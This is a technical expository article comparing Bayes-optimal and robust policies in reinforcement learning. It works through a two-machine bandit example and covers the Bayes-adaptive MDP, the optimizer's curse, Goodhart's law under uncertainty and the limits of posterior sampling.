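# Does a correct Bayesian prior make robustness unnecessary? Bayes-optimal and robust policies compared

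## What are a Bayes-optimal policy and a robust policy?

A Bayes-optimal policy and a robust policy are two kinds of plan for an agent that does not fully know its environment. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average return over a probability distribution of environments the agent might be in. The robust policy has the highest worst-case return across a set of possible environments, which are not assigned probabilities. Both ideas come from mid-twentieth-century statistical decision theory and are now common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. If the distribution is correct, the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return by definition, which raises the question of why anyone would want a robust policy.

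### Environments, policies and two kinds of uncertainty

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state according to transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. The state describes the customer and the contents of the cart, the action is the next product the shop suggests, and the reward is the profit when the customer checks out.

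A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use the whole history of states and actions so far. Write U(π, μ) for the expected return of policy π in the MDP μ, which is the sum of the rewards over a fixed number of rounds, averaged over the randomness in μ and π. (Many papers instead consider infinitely many rounds and multiply each later reward by a further factor γ below 1 so that the sum stays finite.) Every MDP has an optimal policy that involves no randomness and depends only on the current state (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023, *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*), so an agent that knows μ doesn't need memory. If the agent doesn't know μ, past transitions are evidence about which MDP it faces, and a policy without memory doesn't use that evidence.

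Chance within a model is different from uncertainty about the model. A player who knows that a slot machine pays out on half of its pulls still cannot predict the next pull, and practice will not help. If nobody has ever tried the machine, the player does not know the payout rate either, but practice can reveal it. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) give a small demonstration in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They collected data from only one of two machines, which paid out half the time, and fitted a collection of reward models to the data. The models' predictions were nearly the same for that machine, but the spread was roughly ten times as large for the other.

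Both approaches average over chance within a model, and U(π, μ) already includes that average. They differ in how they handle uncertainty about μ.

### The two objectives

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the MDPs it considers possible. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the weight of each MDP by the probability of the observation under that MDP, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The resulting distribution is the posterior. For a machine that pays out with an unknown probability, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of wins and losses. A player who starts with a count of one for each, then sees three wins and one loss, has counts of four and two and expects the next pull to pay out with probability 4/6.

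Let β stand for the agent's current distribution, which is the prior before any data and the posterior afterwards. The Bayesian objective is then

> choose π to maximise U(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U(π, μ),

where the sum runs over the possible MDPs (and becomes an integral if there is a continuum of them). A policy that attains the maximum is Bayes-optimal for β.

A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal given that the true MDP came from β. As Dimitrakakis (2011) cautions in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, it need not be the optimal policy for the true MDP. It is also different from the best policy for the average MDP, the single model whose transition probabilities and rewards are the averages under β. There is nothing to learn about that model, so its best policy gains nothing by exploring.

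Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish two readings of β. It can be simply the agent's subjective belief, or it can be the distribution from which some real process draws the MDP. If the second reading is true and the agent knows this, the return it expects is the return it will actually get on average. A prior is correct in the strict sense when the second reading is true, which Bayes' rule does not guarantee.

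The robust objective replaces the weights with an uncertainty set M, which contains the models the agent wants protection against:

> choose π to maximise the minimum of U(π, μ) over all μ in M.

A common way to build M is to estimate the transition probabilities from data and include every model within some distance of the estimate. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, suggests adjusting the distance to the number of observations behind each estimate, so that the set is wider where there are fewer data. The problem is often described as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, traditionally called Nature, then chooses the model in M that is worst for that policy. The adversary is only a way of describing the minimum and does not imply that the environment is hostile.

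If M contains exactly the MDPs with positive weight under β, any policy's average return is at least as high as its minimum return. A policy's value under the robust objective is therefore never higher than its value under the Bayesian objective. This does not determine which policy is best under each objective, so an example helps.

### Two machines and ten rounds

An agent chooses between two machines in each of ten rounds. The known machine pays 0.6 every round. The unknown machine pays 1 every round in the good world and 0 every round in the bad world, and the prior probability of the good world is p. Because the payoffs within each world are fixed, a single pull of the unknown machine reveals which world the agent is in.

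The agent can play the known machine in every round and earn 6, or it can try the unknown machine once and then play the better one for the remaining rounds. Trying the unknown machine earns 10 in the good world. In the bad world, it earns nothing in the first round and 0.6 in each of the other nine, for a total of 5.4. The average is 10p + 5.4(1 − p), or 5.4 + 4.6p.

The trap version is the same, except that one pull of a bad machine permanently ends all pay from both machines. Trying still earns 10 in the good world but 0 in the bad world, so it earns 10p on average.

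| Version | Policy | Good world | Bad world | Average | Average at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Stay safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reversible | Try once, keep the better machine | 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 + 4.6p | 6.78 |
| Trap | Stay safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trap | Try once | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 |

Suppose p = 0.3. In the reversible version, the Bayes-optimal policy is to try, which yields 6.78 on average. The robust policy, with both worlds in its uncertainty set, is to stay safe, because the worst-case value is 6 for staying safe and 5.4 for trying. In the trap version, both policies stay safe. The Bayes-optimal policy switches to trying there only when p exceeds 0.6, compared with about 0.13 in the reversible version.

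The thresholds differ only because the downside does. In both versions, a good machine is worth 4 more than staying safe. A bad one is worth 0.6 less than staying safe in the reversible version and 6 less in the trap version. The Bayes-optimal policy stays safe when doing so has the higher expected value, which depends on p. The robust policy in this example ignores p, so it stays safe at p = 0.3 and would also stay safe at p = 0.99.

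The example also shows what regret measures. The regret of a policy in an MDP is the return it loses there compared with the best policy for that MDP:

> R(π, μ) = U∗(μ) − U(π, μ),

where U∗(μ) is the highest return that any policy can have in μ. In the reversible version, staying safe has a regret of 4 in the good world and 0 in the bad one, and trying has a regret of 0 in the good world and 0.6 in the bad one. Bayesian regret is the average of R(π, μ) over MDPs drawn from the prior. At p = 0.3 it is 1.2 for staying safe and 0.42 for trying. The gap between them is 0.78, exactly the gap between the average returns. This is no accident. U∗(μ) does not depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest average return is always the one with the lowest Bayesian regret. But the lowest Bayesian regret is usually above zero, since even a Bayes-optimal agent has to pay for information that an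 all-knowing one would have for free.

The choice between return and regret matters more for worst cases. In the reversible version, staying safe has the better worst-case return, but trying has the smaller worst-case regret, at most 0.6 compared with 4 for staying safe. Both policies are robust in the sense that each is best by one of these two measures. Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret because an unrestricted worst case over returns can be absurd. The worst environment could be one in which every reward is zero, and then all policies look equally good. Below, "worst case" means worst-case return unless regret is mentioned.

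### Making the belief part of the state

At p = 0.3, the first pull of the unknown machine pays 0.3 on average, half of what the known machine pays. The Bayes-optimal policy is still to pull the unknown machine. A formal model called the Bayes-adaptive MDP shows what makes up for the lower payout.

The device enlarges the state. A state of the new process, or hyper-state, is a pair that consists of the ordinary state and the agent's current belief. The agent always knows its own belief, so nothing in the new process is hidden, and the agent can solve it like any other known MDP. In the two-machine example the hyper-state is the probability p of the good world together with the number n of rounds left. Let V(p, n) be the highest average return from there on. In the reversible version,

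> V(p, n) = the larger of 0.6 + V(p, n − 1) and p[1 + V(1, n − 1)] + (1 − p)V(0, n − 1).

The first option is to pull the known machine, which leaves the belief unchanged. The second is to pull the unknown one, which moves the belief to 1 or 0. Once the agent is certain, V(1, n) = n and V(0, n) = 0.6n. With p = 0.3 and ten rounds left, pulling the unknown machine is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5.4 = 6.78. Pulling the known machine is worth only 6.66, because the agent would then try the unknown one a round later and have one round fewer to benefit if it is good.

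The first pull gives up 0.3 in immediate reward for a 30% chance of an extra 0.4 in each of the nine remaining rounds, which is worth 1.08. The net gain is the same 0.78 as before. The calculation needs no added bonus for curiosity, because it already values information by the extra reward gained from changing later actions. With three rounds left at p = 0.3, trying is no longer worth it. In the trap version, bad news comes too late to act on.

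The general construction works in the same way. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe it for an MDP with finitely many states, known rewards and unknown transition probabilities. The belief is a table φ of counts, with one entry φ(s, a, s′) for each transition from a state s to a state s′ under an action a. The agent's probability that action a leads from s to s′ is the count for that transition divided by the total count for s and a. The value of a hyper-state then satisfies

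> V(s, φ) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, φ) V(s′, φ′) },

where R(s, a) is the reward, P is that ratio of counts, and φ′ is the table φ with the observed transition's count raised by one. Replace φ′ with φ and the result is the ordinary equation for the average MDP, in which learning is worth nothing. The whole value of exploration lies in that one prime.

Computing a Bayes-optimal policy exactly is hard because there are so many hyper-states. Each step can raise any of several counts, and by the same survey's estimate, the number of reachable hyper-states grows roughly as the number of states raised to the power of the number of steps. With five states and ten steps, that is nearly ten million. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (1996), called the general problem intractable, but noted that bandits (slot-machine problems) have relatively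 efficient exact methods. For larger problems, researchers use approximations such as posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one MDP from the posterior and acts optimally for that MDP.

A robust policy can also learn, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and the agent then returns to the start. The uncertainty set contains two models, which differ in which action leads to the good state. Without memory, the best worst-case policy is to choose at random every time. A policy with memory can choose at random once, then repeat that action if it reached the good state and switch if it didn't. With γ = 0.9, this raises the worst-case expected return from about 2.37 to about 4.29.

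However, the guarantee drops back to 2.37 if the set also includes all the models in between. In one of these, each action reaches the good state half the time, so there is nothing to learn. How much a robust policy explores therefore depends heavily on which models the designer put into the set, much as a Bayes-optimal policy depends on the prior.

### Where the two approaches come from

The Bayesian approach takes its framework from Abraham Wald, who recast statistics as a theory of decisions between 1939 and 1950. Wald used priors largely as a mathematical tool for finding good decision rules. Leonard Savage gave them a larger role, arguing in the 1950s that a rational person's preferences amount to maximising expected utility under a subjective probability distribution. Savage also proposed minimax regret in 1951, so the Bayesian and robust approaches have never been quite separate. Ghavamzadeh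 and colleagues trace the extension to sequential problems to control theory and to Feldbaum's 1961 work on dual control, where an action both steers a system and reveals something about it. In the doctoral thesis *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), Silver observed that most earlier studies had assumed the transition probabilities and rewards were known exactly, and gave them a Bayesian treatment instead. Duff introduced the present form of the Bayes-adaptive MDP in the dissertation *Optimal learning* (2002).

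Robust policies also trace back to Wald, through his maximin rule, which ranks decisions by their worst outcomes. Grand-Clément dates the rule's application to MDPs to a 1973 article by Satia and Lave, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. The article covers both approaches and uses worst-case and best-case policies to put lower and upper bounds on the Bayesian return. Research on robust MDPs expanded thirty years later. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) showed that, for suitable uncertainty sets, the robust problem has the same worst-case computational complexity as an ordinary MDP, whereas the Bayesian problem is much harder. Iyengar (2005) attached a set of distributions to each state-action pair and identified the property that makes such methods work. This property, called rectangularity,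 means that the distribution for each pair can vary independently of the others. Without some such property, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast general algorithm. But rectangularity can be unrealistic. If a single unknown quantity governs two states, a rectangular set still lets it take its worst value in each state separately, so the policy guards against combinations that cannot occur.

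Later work tied the uncertainty set more closely to data. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem built the set as a confidence region, which contains the unknown parameters with a probability fixed in advance. If that probability is 95%, there is at least a 95% chance that the robust policy's return in the true MDP is no lower than its computed worst case.

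## Why would a correct prior make robustness unnecessary?

A robust policy trades average return for a worst-case guarantee. If the prior is correct, no policy has a higher average return than the Bayes-optimal one, so a robust policy can at best tie with it. The proof takes only a few lines, but its conditions are harder to specify, especially what it means for a prior to be correct.

### The theorem and its proof

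Suppose the true MDP μ comes from the distribution β and the agent knows β. Write U∗(β) for the highest value of U(π, β) over all policies, including those that use the whole history. Then every policy π satisfies

> U(π, β) ≤ U∗(β) ≤ Σ β(μ) U∗(μ).

Because the MDP comes from β, a policy's actual expected return is the average of U(π, μ) under β, which is U(π, β). The Bayes-optimal policy maximises this quantity over all policies, including the robust one, so the robust policy cannot have a higher expected return. The sum on the right is the average return of an agent who learns μ before the first round, and no policy can exceed it because no policy earns more than U∗(μ) in any μ. As Kleine Buening and colleagues note, both inequalities hold by definition. The conclusion that robustness is unnecessary depends on the assumption that the MDP really does come from β.

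The theorem applies however the designer chose the rival policy. It covers policies that maximise the worst-case return, policies that minimise the worst-case regret, and policies that someone made more cautious by instinct.

Switching to a cautious policy later doesn't raise the expected return either. Suppose that after some possible history, a cautious policy had a higher expected return under the posterior than the Bayes-optimal policy had from that point on. The agent could then follow the Bayes-optimal policy, switch to the cautious one if that history occurred, and get a higher expected return under the prior than the Bayes-optimal policy does. This is impossible because the Bayes-optimal policy has, by definition, the highest expected return under the prior.

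Randomising doesn't help a Bayesian agent either. The expected return of a random choice between two plans is a weighted average of their expected returns, which is never more than that of the better plan. Kleine Buening and colleagues recall that for any distribution over MDPs, some deterministic policy is optimal. But a robust agent may need to randomise, as in Grand-Clément's example, where either of two actions might have been the good one.

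Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any policy's Bayesian regret is the Bayes-optimal policy's Bayesian regret plus the policy's shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy. In the reversible two-machine example at p = 0.3, an agent who knew the world in advance would earn 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 on average, which is 0.42 more than the Bayes-optimal policy and 1.2 more than the robust policy, which stays safe. The robust policy's regret of 1.2 therefore consists of 0.42 that no agent can avoid without knowing the world and a shortfall of 0.78 due to robustness. This shortfall is 4.6p − 0.6 when p is above about 0.13, so it rises to 1.7 at p = 0.5 and to 3.95 at p = 0.99. Below 0.13, both policies stay safe and the shortfall is zero.

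These are averages, and the policy with the higher average can still lose more often. At p = 0.3, trying does worse in seven games out of ten, but it loses much less in those games than it gains in the other three.

In the trap version at p = 0.3, the Bayes-optimal policy stays safe without a worst-case rule, because the expected return already includes the full loss of pay, weighted by its probability. Adding a worst-case rule would change nothing at p = 0.3, but at p = 0.7 it would replace a policy worth 7 on average with one worth 6.

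### The optimizer's curse

A familiar reason to distrust this result is that people who choose whatever looks best are regularly disappointed, and maximising expected return seems to be an extreme case of choosing that way. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains where the disappointment comes from and when it goes away.

Suppose an analyst estimates the values of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero whatever the true values are. The chosen option's estimate is still too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its error is positive.

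The proof is short. Let x be an option's estimate and v its true value. Let c be the option the analyst chooses and b the option that is truly best. Then x(c) ≥ x(b), because c has the highest estimate, and v(c) ≤ v(b), because b has the highest value. It follows that

> x(c) − v(c) ≥ x(b) − v(b).

The right-hand side averages zero because b depends only on the true values and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side is the analyst's disappointment, so the average disappointment is at least zero, and it is positive if there is any chance of choosing wrongly.

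Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's numerical examples. If three options are all worth zero and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54. The effect shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. For options worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes to a simulation error. Positive correlation between the errors also reduces the disappointment, since a mistake that raises every estimate equally doesn't favour any option.

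The remedy is to start with a prior over the true values, update it on the estimates using Bayes' rule, and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short argument that this works. The estimates determine which option the analyst chooses. Given those estimates, the average true value of the chosen option is its posterior mean, which is also the analyst's forecast. Since the forecast is right on average for every set of estimates, it is right on average overall.

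The same reasoning shows that the choices are better too. Under any rule for choosing, the average true value of the chosen option equals the average of its posterior mean, so no rule achieves a higher average true value than always choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. This is the theorem for an agent who acts only once.

An example with normal distributions shows the size of the correction. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, takes it from the statistician Stephen Senn. A company tests several compounds. Their true effects come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement adds a normal error with variance 4. The posterior mean is then the measurement multiplied by

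> prior variance / (prior variance + error variance) = 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5.

With ten compounds, the highest measurement averages 1.54 × √5, or about 3.44. The true effect of that compound averages a fifth of this, 0.69. A company that reports the measurement itself will overestimate the effect by 2.75 on average, while one that reports the posterior mean will have an average error of zero.

The number of compounds doesn't appear in the correction. Dawid, whom Yekutieli quotes, explains that a posterior already takes account of all the data, so it doesn't matter whether the company singled out the compound before or after seeing the results. But if the company is unsure of the average effect in this class, the posterior has to use every measurement, because the other compounds' results are evidence about that average. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) distinguishes this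 full posterior, which needs no correction for selection, from one that uses only the selected compound's measurement.

In Senn's example, the correction changes the forecast but not the choice, since dividing every measurement by five preserves their order. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, likewise describes the curse in general as a problem of overoptimistic estimates, which are different from bad decisions. But the choice can change if some measurements are noisier than others. Suppose one compound measures 3 with an error variance of 4, and another measures 1 with an error variance of 0.25. Their posterior means are 0.6 and 0.8, so the company should choose the compound with the lower measurement.

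A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50 coins. Nine others have labels that can be wrong by up to 20. The highest of these labels is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins.

The remedy works only if the true values come from the prior. If the company believes that the effects have a variance of 16 instead of 1, it will multiply the highest measurement by 0.8 and forecast 2.75, although the true average is still 0.69. It will choose the same compound as before if all the errors have equal variance, but between the two unequally measured compounds, it will choose the one with the noisier measurement and get 0.6 instead of 0.8.

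A very wide prior is a strong assumption, though it can seem like a modest way to express ignorance. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises the puzzle of how choosing by posterior mean can be free of the optimizer's curse when, with a wide enough prior, it is almost the same as choosing by raw estimate, which is not. This is possible because, if the true values really were so widely spread, the best option would usually be far ahead and the analyst would rarely choose wrongly. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) discusses an example of Dawid's in which an analyst reports a measurement, with a standard deviation of 1, only if it is positive. A wide prior leaves the measurement almost unchanged, which is reasonable if the true value is far above zero. But if the true value is zero, the reports average about 0.8.

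### Goodhart's law

The same mathematics applies to an agent that is uncertain about its goal. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neth explains in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the law matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Designers cannot write down everything they value, so they give the system a simpler proxy to maximise.

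Let v(a) be the true value of an action a and w(a) its proxy score, which equals the true value plus an error that averages zero. An agent that picks the action with the highest w(a) suffers the optimizer's curse. Now suppose the agent has correct beliefs about the true values and about how the errors arise. It can calculate

> f(a) = E[ v(a) | all the proxy scores ],

the expected true value of each action given the scores, and choose the action that maximises f. For that action, the average of f(a) equals the average of v(a), by the same argument as for the posterior mean. So f remains an accurate measure even when the agent makes it the target. No other way of choosing from the proxy scores gives a higher average true value.

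Such an agent can be wary of very high scores. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The gauge that produces the scores has an error variance of 1 nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it is faulty and the variance is 100. A score of 3 probably comes from a working gauge, and the expected true value is 1.32. A score of 8 almost certainly comes from a faulty one, and the expected true value is only 0.08. The agent therefore prefers an action that scores 3 to one that scores 8, without needing a separate rule against extreme scores.

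Goodhart's law can also operate without noise if the proxy leaves out something that matters. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is happiness plus beauty, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. From a starting point with 3 of each, maximising happiness alone lowers the true value from 6 to about 4.25, because beauty falls to zero. Neth mostly leaves uncertainty aside, but we can add it to this example. An agent that gives even odds to beauty mattering as much as happiness or not at all would choose about 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. If beauty does matter, the true value of that choice is 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.64. But an agent that is certain beauty doesn't matter would maximise happiness alone, however carefully it calculates.

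The derivation therefore requires the agent's beliefs to cover every way the proxy can fail. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew an earlier claim that Bayes' rule defeats even the noise-driven form of Goodhart's law, and doubted that a mixture of imperfect proxies is any safer to optimise than a single one.

### Which sense of "correct" does the theorem need?

The theorem assumes that expected return is the real goal, that the prior is correct, and that the agent computes the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. The assumption about the prior needs the most care, because "correct" can mean several things.

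A prior is correct in the strict sense when the true MDP is drawn from it. For example, suppose 30% of the unknown machines in a hall are good, and an agent who knows that percentage picks one at random. The theorem then describes what such agents earn on average. The draw must also not depend on the policy. If the owner of the hall can see the agent's policy before choosing the machine, 30% is no longer the right probability that the machine is good.

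A prior can also be correct in the sense that it honestly expresses what the agent believes. The theorem still holds, but it shows only that no policy is better by the agent's own estimate. Suppose an agent has 100 fair coins but believes that, for each coin, every possible rate of heads is equally likely. It flips each coin three times, and about a dozen land heads every time. The agent's posterior mean for each of those coins is 4/5, while the true rate is 1/2. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly and expects these estimates to be right on average, but they are all too high by 3/10.

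Yekutieli cites a related distinction by Mandel and Rinott, who show that selection doesn't affect Bayesian inference if the unknown value is drawn from the prior separately for each experiment, but does if all the experiments share one unknown value. The coins are of the second kind because they share a rate of heads, but the agent's prior treats them as unrelated. Ben-Haim raises a more basic objection to the Bayesian remedy, asking where an analyst would get the necessary distributions. The lecture notes propose a robust alternative: set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option that still meets it under the largest errors in the estimates.

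Calibration is a more objective standard. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. The theorem requires more than calibration on individual events. The whole joint distribution must be correct, because the agent uses it to learn. Suppose the reversible version has a second unknown machine, and each of the two is good in 30% of games. The agent believes the machines are independent, but they are always both good or both bad. Its opening forecast for each machine is calibrated. After finding that the first machine is bad, though, the agent still gives the second a 30% chance of being good and tries it, which wastes a round. It expects to earn 7.24 on average but earns 6.36, whereas an agent that knew about the link would earn 6.78.

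In the weakest sense, a prior is correct if it gives the truth some positive probability, an assumption called realizability. Enough data can sometimes make up for a poor prior that meets this condition, but the agent may never collect the data. Suppose 30% of machines are good and the agent's prior gives the good world a probability of 1%. The prior meets the condition in every game, but 1% is below the threshold for trying the unknown machine. The agent therefore plays the known machine in every round, learns nothing and loses 0.78 per game on average, the same as the robust policy.

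A claim about actual average returns requires a prior that is correct in the strict sense. If the prior is only the agent's honest belief, the conclusion is about what the agent should do given that belief. Calibrated forecasts of single events are not enough for either claim, and neither is assigning some probability to the truth.

### Inexact computation

Even with a correct prior, an agent that only approximates the Bayes-optimal policy may do worse than a robust one. The theorem doesn't cover approximations, and the calculation itself can reintroduce the optimizer's curse. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the example of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. It updates each estimate using the highest of its current estimates for the next state. Because the same noisy estimates determine both which action looks best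 and how good it looks, the update tends to be too high even if every estimate was unbiased beforehand.

Ni and colleagues faced this problem when they removed the usual penalties for uncertainty from an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset. They explain that an agent with a correct posterior should simulate each episode to its end. But errors in learned models build up over a long simulation, while a short one relies heavily on an estimate of later rewards, which tends to be too high. They therefore ran long simulations and stopped them where their models disagreed too much. A penalty for uncertainty in an algorithm like this may be making up for errors in the calculation, even if the prior is correct.

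### When the average is not the goal

In the trap version at p = 0.7, trying immediately earns 7 on average and staying safe earns 6, but trying also has a 30% chance of earning nothing. Many people would refuse that gamble even if they were certain the 30% was accurate. Their refusal doesn't contradict the theorem, because they are not trying to maximise expected return.

One way to represent their preference is a concave utility function, under which each extra unit of return is worth less than the one before. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of its total return. The best policy then plays the known machine for five rounds, earning 3, and tries the unknown machine in the sixth. Its average return is 6.5 instead of 7, but it never earns less than 3. The theorem still applies once utility replaces return in the proof, and the policy that maximises the expected square root of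 return is the Bayes-optimal policy for a different goal. The only added requirement is that the agent keep track of how much it has earned so far.

Another option is to limit the chance of disaster. If the agent may spring the trap with a probability of at most 5%, its best policy is to randomise at the start, trying with a probability of one in six and otherwise staying safe, which earns about 6.17 on average. A limit like this rules out some policies, so the best one that remains cannot have a higher expected return than the Bayes-optimal policy. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) likewise minimises a bound on regret that holds with high confidence, instead of optimising the average. It notes that expected regret is easier to minimise, because if rewards are linear in the unknown quantities, the agent only has to maximise the return at their posterior mean.

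Both kinds of caution still rely on the prior. The agent with the square-root utility uses the 70% and 30% to decide when to try, and the agent with the 5% limit uses them to work out how often it may try. If the prior is correct, neither needs an uncertainty set around those figures. Ni and colleagues call maximising the expected return under the posterior "ambiguity-neutrality", a term they trace to Daniel Ellsberg's work in 1961. An ambiguity-neutral agent treats a 30% chance that comes from its uncertainty about the model exactly like a 30% chance on a wheel it has watched a thousand times. Someone who would give up some expected return to avoid the first but not the second has yet another goal, and the theorem doesn't show that this person is wrong.

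## Does planning against sampled models give the Bayes-optimal policy?

Exact Bayes-optimal planning is rarely feasible, so most practical methods work with MDPs sampled from the posterior. These methods approach the Bayes-optimal policy, given enough samples and computation, if they search for a single policy and score each candidate on all the samples. Solving each sampled MDP separately does not guarantee this, even with a correct prior and unlimited samples.

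The Bayesian objective is computed by evaluating the same policy π on every MDP μ. Solving each sampled MDP separately gives a different π for each μ, which is the best plan for an agent that already knows which MDP it is in. That agent has nothing to learn, so its plan never gives up reward for information.

### Posterior sampling

Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, brought posterior sampling from bandits to MDPs. The agent repeats four steps:

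1. Draw one MDP from the posterior.
2. Compute the optimal policy for that MDP.
3. Follow this policy for a whole episode.
4. Update the posterior on what happened.

Strens kept each sampled model for a whole episode so that exploration would be consistent. Reaching an untested part of an environment can take many steps in one direction, and an agent that changed models at every step might never get there.

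In the two-machine example at p = 0.3, the agent draws one world for the whole ten-round episode. With probability 0.3 it draws the good world and plays the unknown machine in every round, which earns 10 if the world is good and 0 if not, or 3 on average. Otherwise it plays the known machine and earns 6. Its average reward is therefore 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.1. Both versions give the same figure because the agent doesn't change its policy until the episode ends.

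If the agent draws again before every round, it can switch machines after a bad result. This helps in the reversible version but does harm in the trap version, because every new draw is another chance to trigger the trap. The probability that the agent pulls the unknown machine at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97.

| Average return in one episode, p = 0.3 | Reversible | Trap |
|---|---|---|
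| Bayes-optimal policy | 6.78 | 6 |
| Staying safe (the robust policy) | 6 | 6 |
| Posterior sampling, one draw per episode | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Posterior sampling, a new draw every round | 6.52 | 3.68 |

With one draw per episode, posterior sampling does worse than the robust policy in both versions, even though its prior is correct. Its Bayesian regret in a single episode is 10p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent is most uncertain. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the same kind of curve for a pair of small MDPs. Posterior sampling's regret is also quadratic in the belief there, while the Bayes-optimal policy's regret is piecewise linear and lies below it.

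Drawing more models doesn't help if the agent still solves each one separately. Strens suggested, as a possible extension, drawing several models and choosing the action with the highest average predicted return. In the reversible version, starting with the known machine is worth 9.6 in the good world and 6 in the bad one, if the agent plays optimally for that world afterwards. The average is 7.08. Starting with the unknown machine averages 6.78, so the agent chooses the known machine. But it can only get 9.6 by switching to the unknown machine in round two, which it has no reason to do. The comparison favors the known machine in every round, so the agent never tries the unknown one and never learns anything.

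Posterior sampling never takes certain useful actions. Suppose the trap version has a third option, an inspection that takes one round, earns nothing and reveals which world the agent is in. Inspecting first earns 9 in the good world, where playing the unknown machine at once would earn 10, and 5.4 in the bad world, where staying safe would earn 6. Inspecting is therefore suboptimal in both worlds, so posterior sampling never does it. Yet inspecting first earns 6.48 on average, more than any other policy. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) prove in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that, in general, a Bayes-optimal policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every MDP the agent considers possible.

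### Low regret over many episodes

Posterior sampling has a good reputation because of what it achieves in the long run. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, considered an agent that plays repeated episodes of τ rounds in one unknown MDP with S states and A actions. After T rounds in total, they proved, its Bayesian regret is at most of the order of

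> τ S √(A T log(SAT)).

Since this grows only slightly faster than √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The result holds for any prior, provided the true MDP is drawn from it. The agent must also know the states, the actions and the episode length. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and every episode must start from the same distribution of initial states.

The proof uses a symmetry. At the start of an episode, given everything the agent has seen, the true MDP and the sampled MDP have the same distribution. The highest achievable return therefore has the same average in both. In the sampled MDP, that return is simply what the sample predicts for the agent's policy. It follows that

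> expected regret = average return the sample predicts − average return the policy earns.

In the two-machine example, the sample predicts 7.2 on average and the policy earns 5.1, so the regret is 2.1. A gap like this means the sampled model is wrong about something the agent encounters, so the agent gets data to correct it. The rest of the proof bounds how quickly these errors shrink as the agent visits each state and action more often.

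Suppose the agent plays many ten-round episodes with the same two machines, and both work again at the start of each episode. Posterior sampling loses an average of 2.1 per episode until it first draws the good world, which takes 3.3 episodes on average. After that, it knows which world is the true one. Its total expected regret is therefore at most 7, however many episodes follow, or 0.007 per episode over a thousand episodes. A Bayes-optimal agent planning for the same episodes loses only 0.42 in total in the reversible version. In the trap version, it waits until the last round of the first episode, when springing the trap loses only 0.6, and its total loss is 1.5. These differences hardly matter over a thousand episodes, but an agent that plays only one episode has no later episodes in which to make up what it lost by exploring.

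The bound is almost uninformative for short runs. With two machines and the constants in the paper's appendix, which Osband and colleagues did not try to optimise, it takes roughly 7,000 episodes for the bound to fall below the trivial bound of a loss of 1 in every round.

The restarts matter even more. The theorem doesn't cover a trap that also ends all reward in later episodes. In the bad world, posterior sampling will almost certainly trigger such a trap eventually and then lose 6 per episode forever. Its average regret at p = 0.3 approaches 4.2 per episode, compared with 1.2 for an agent that always stays safe.

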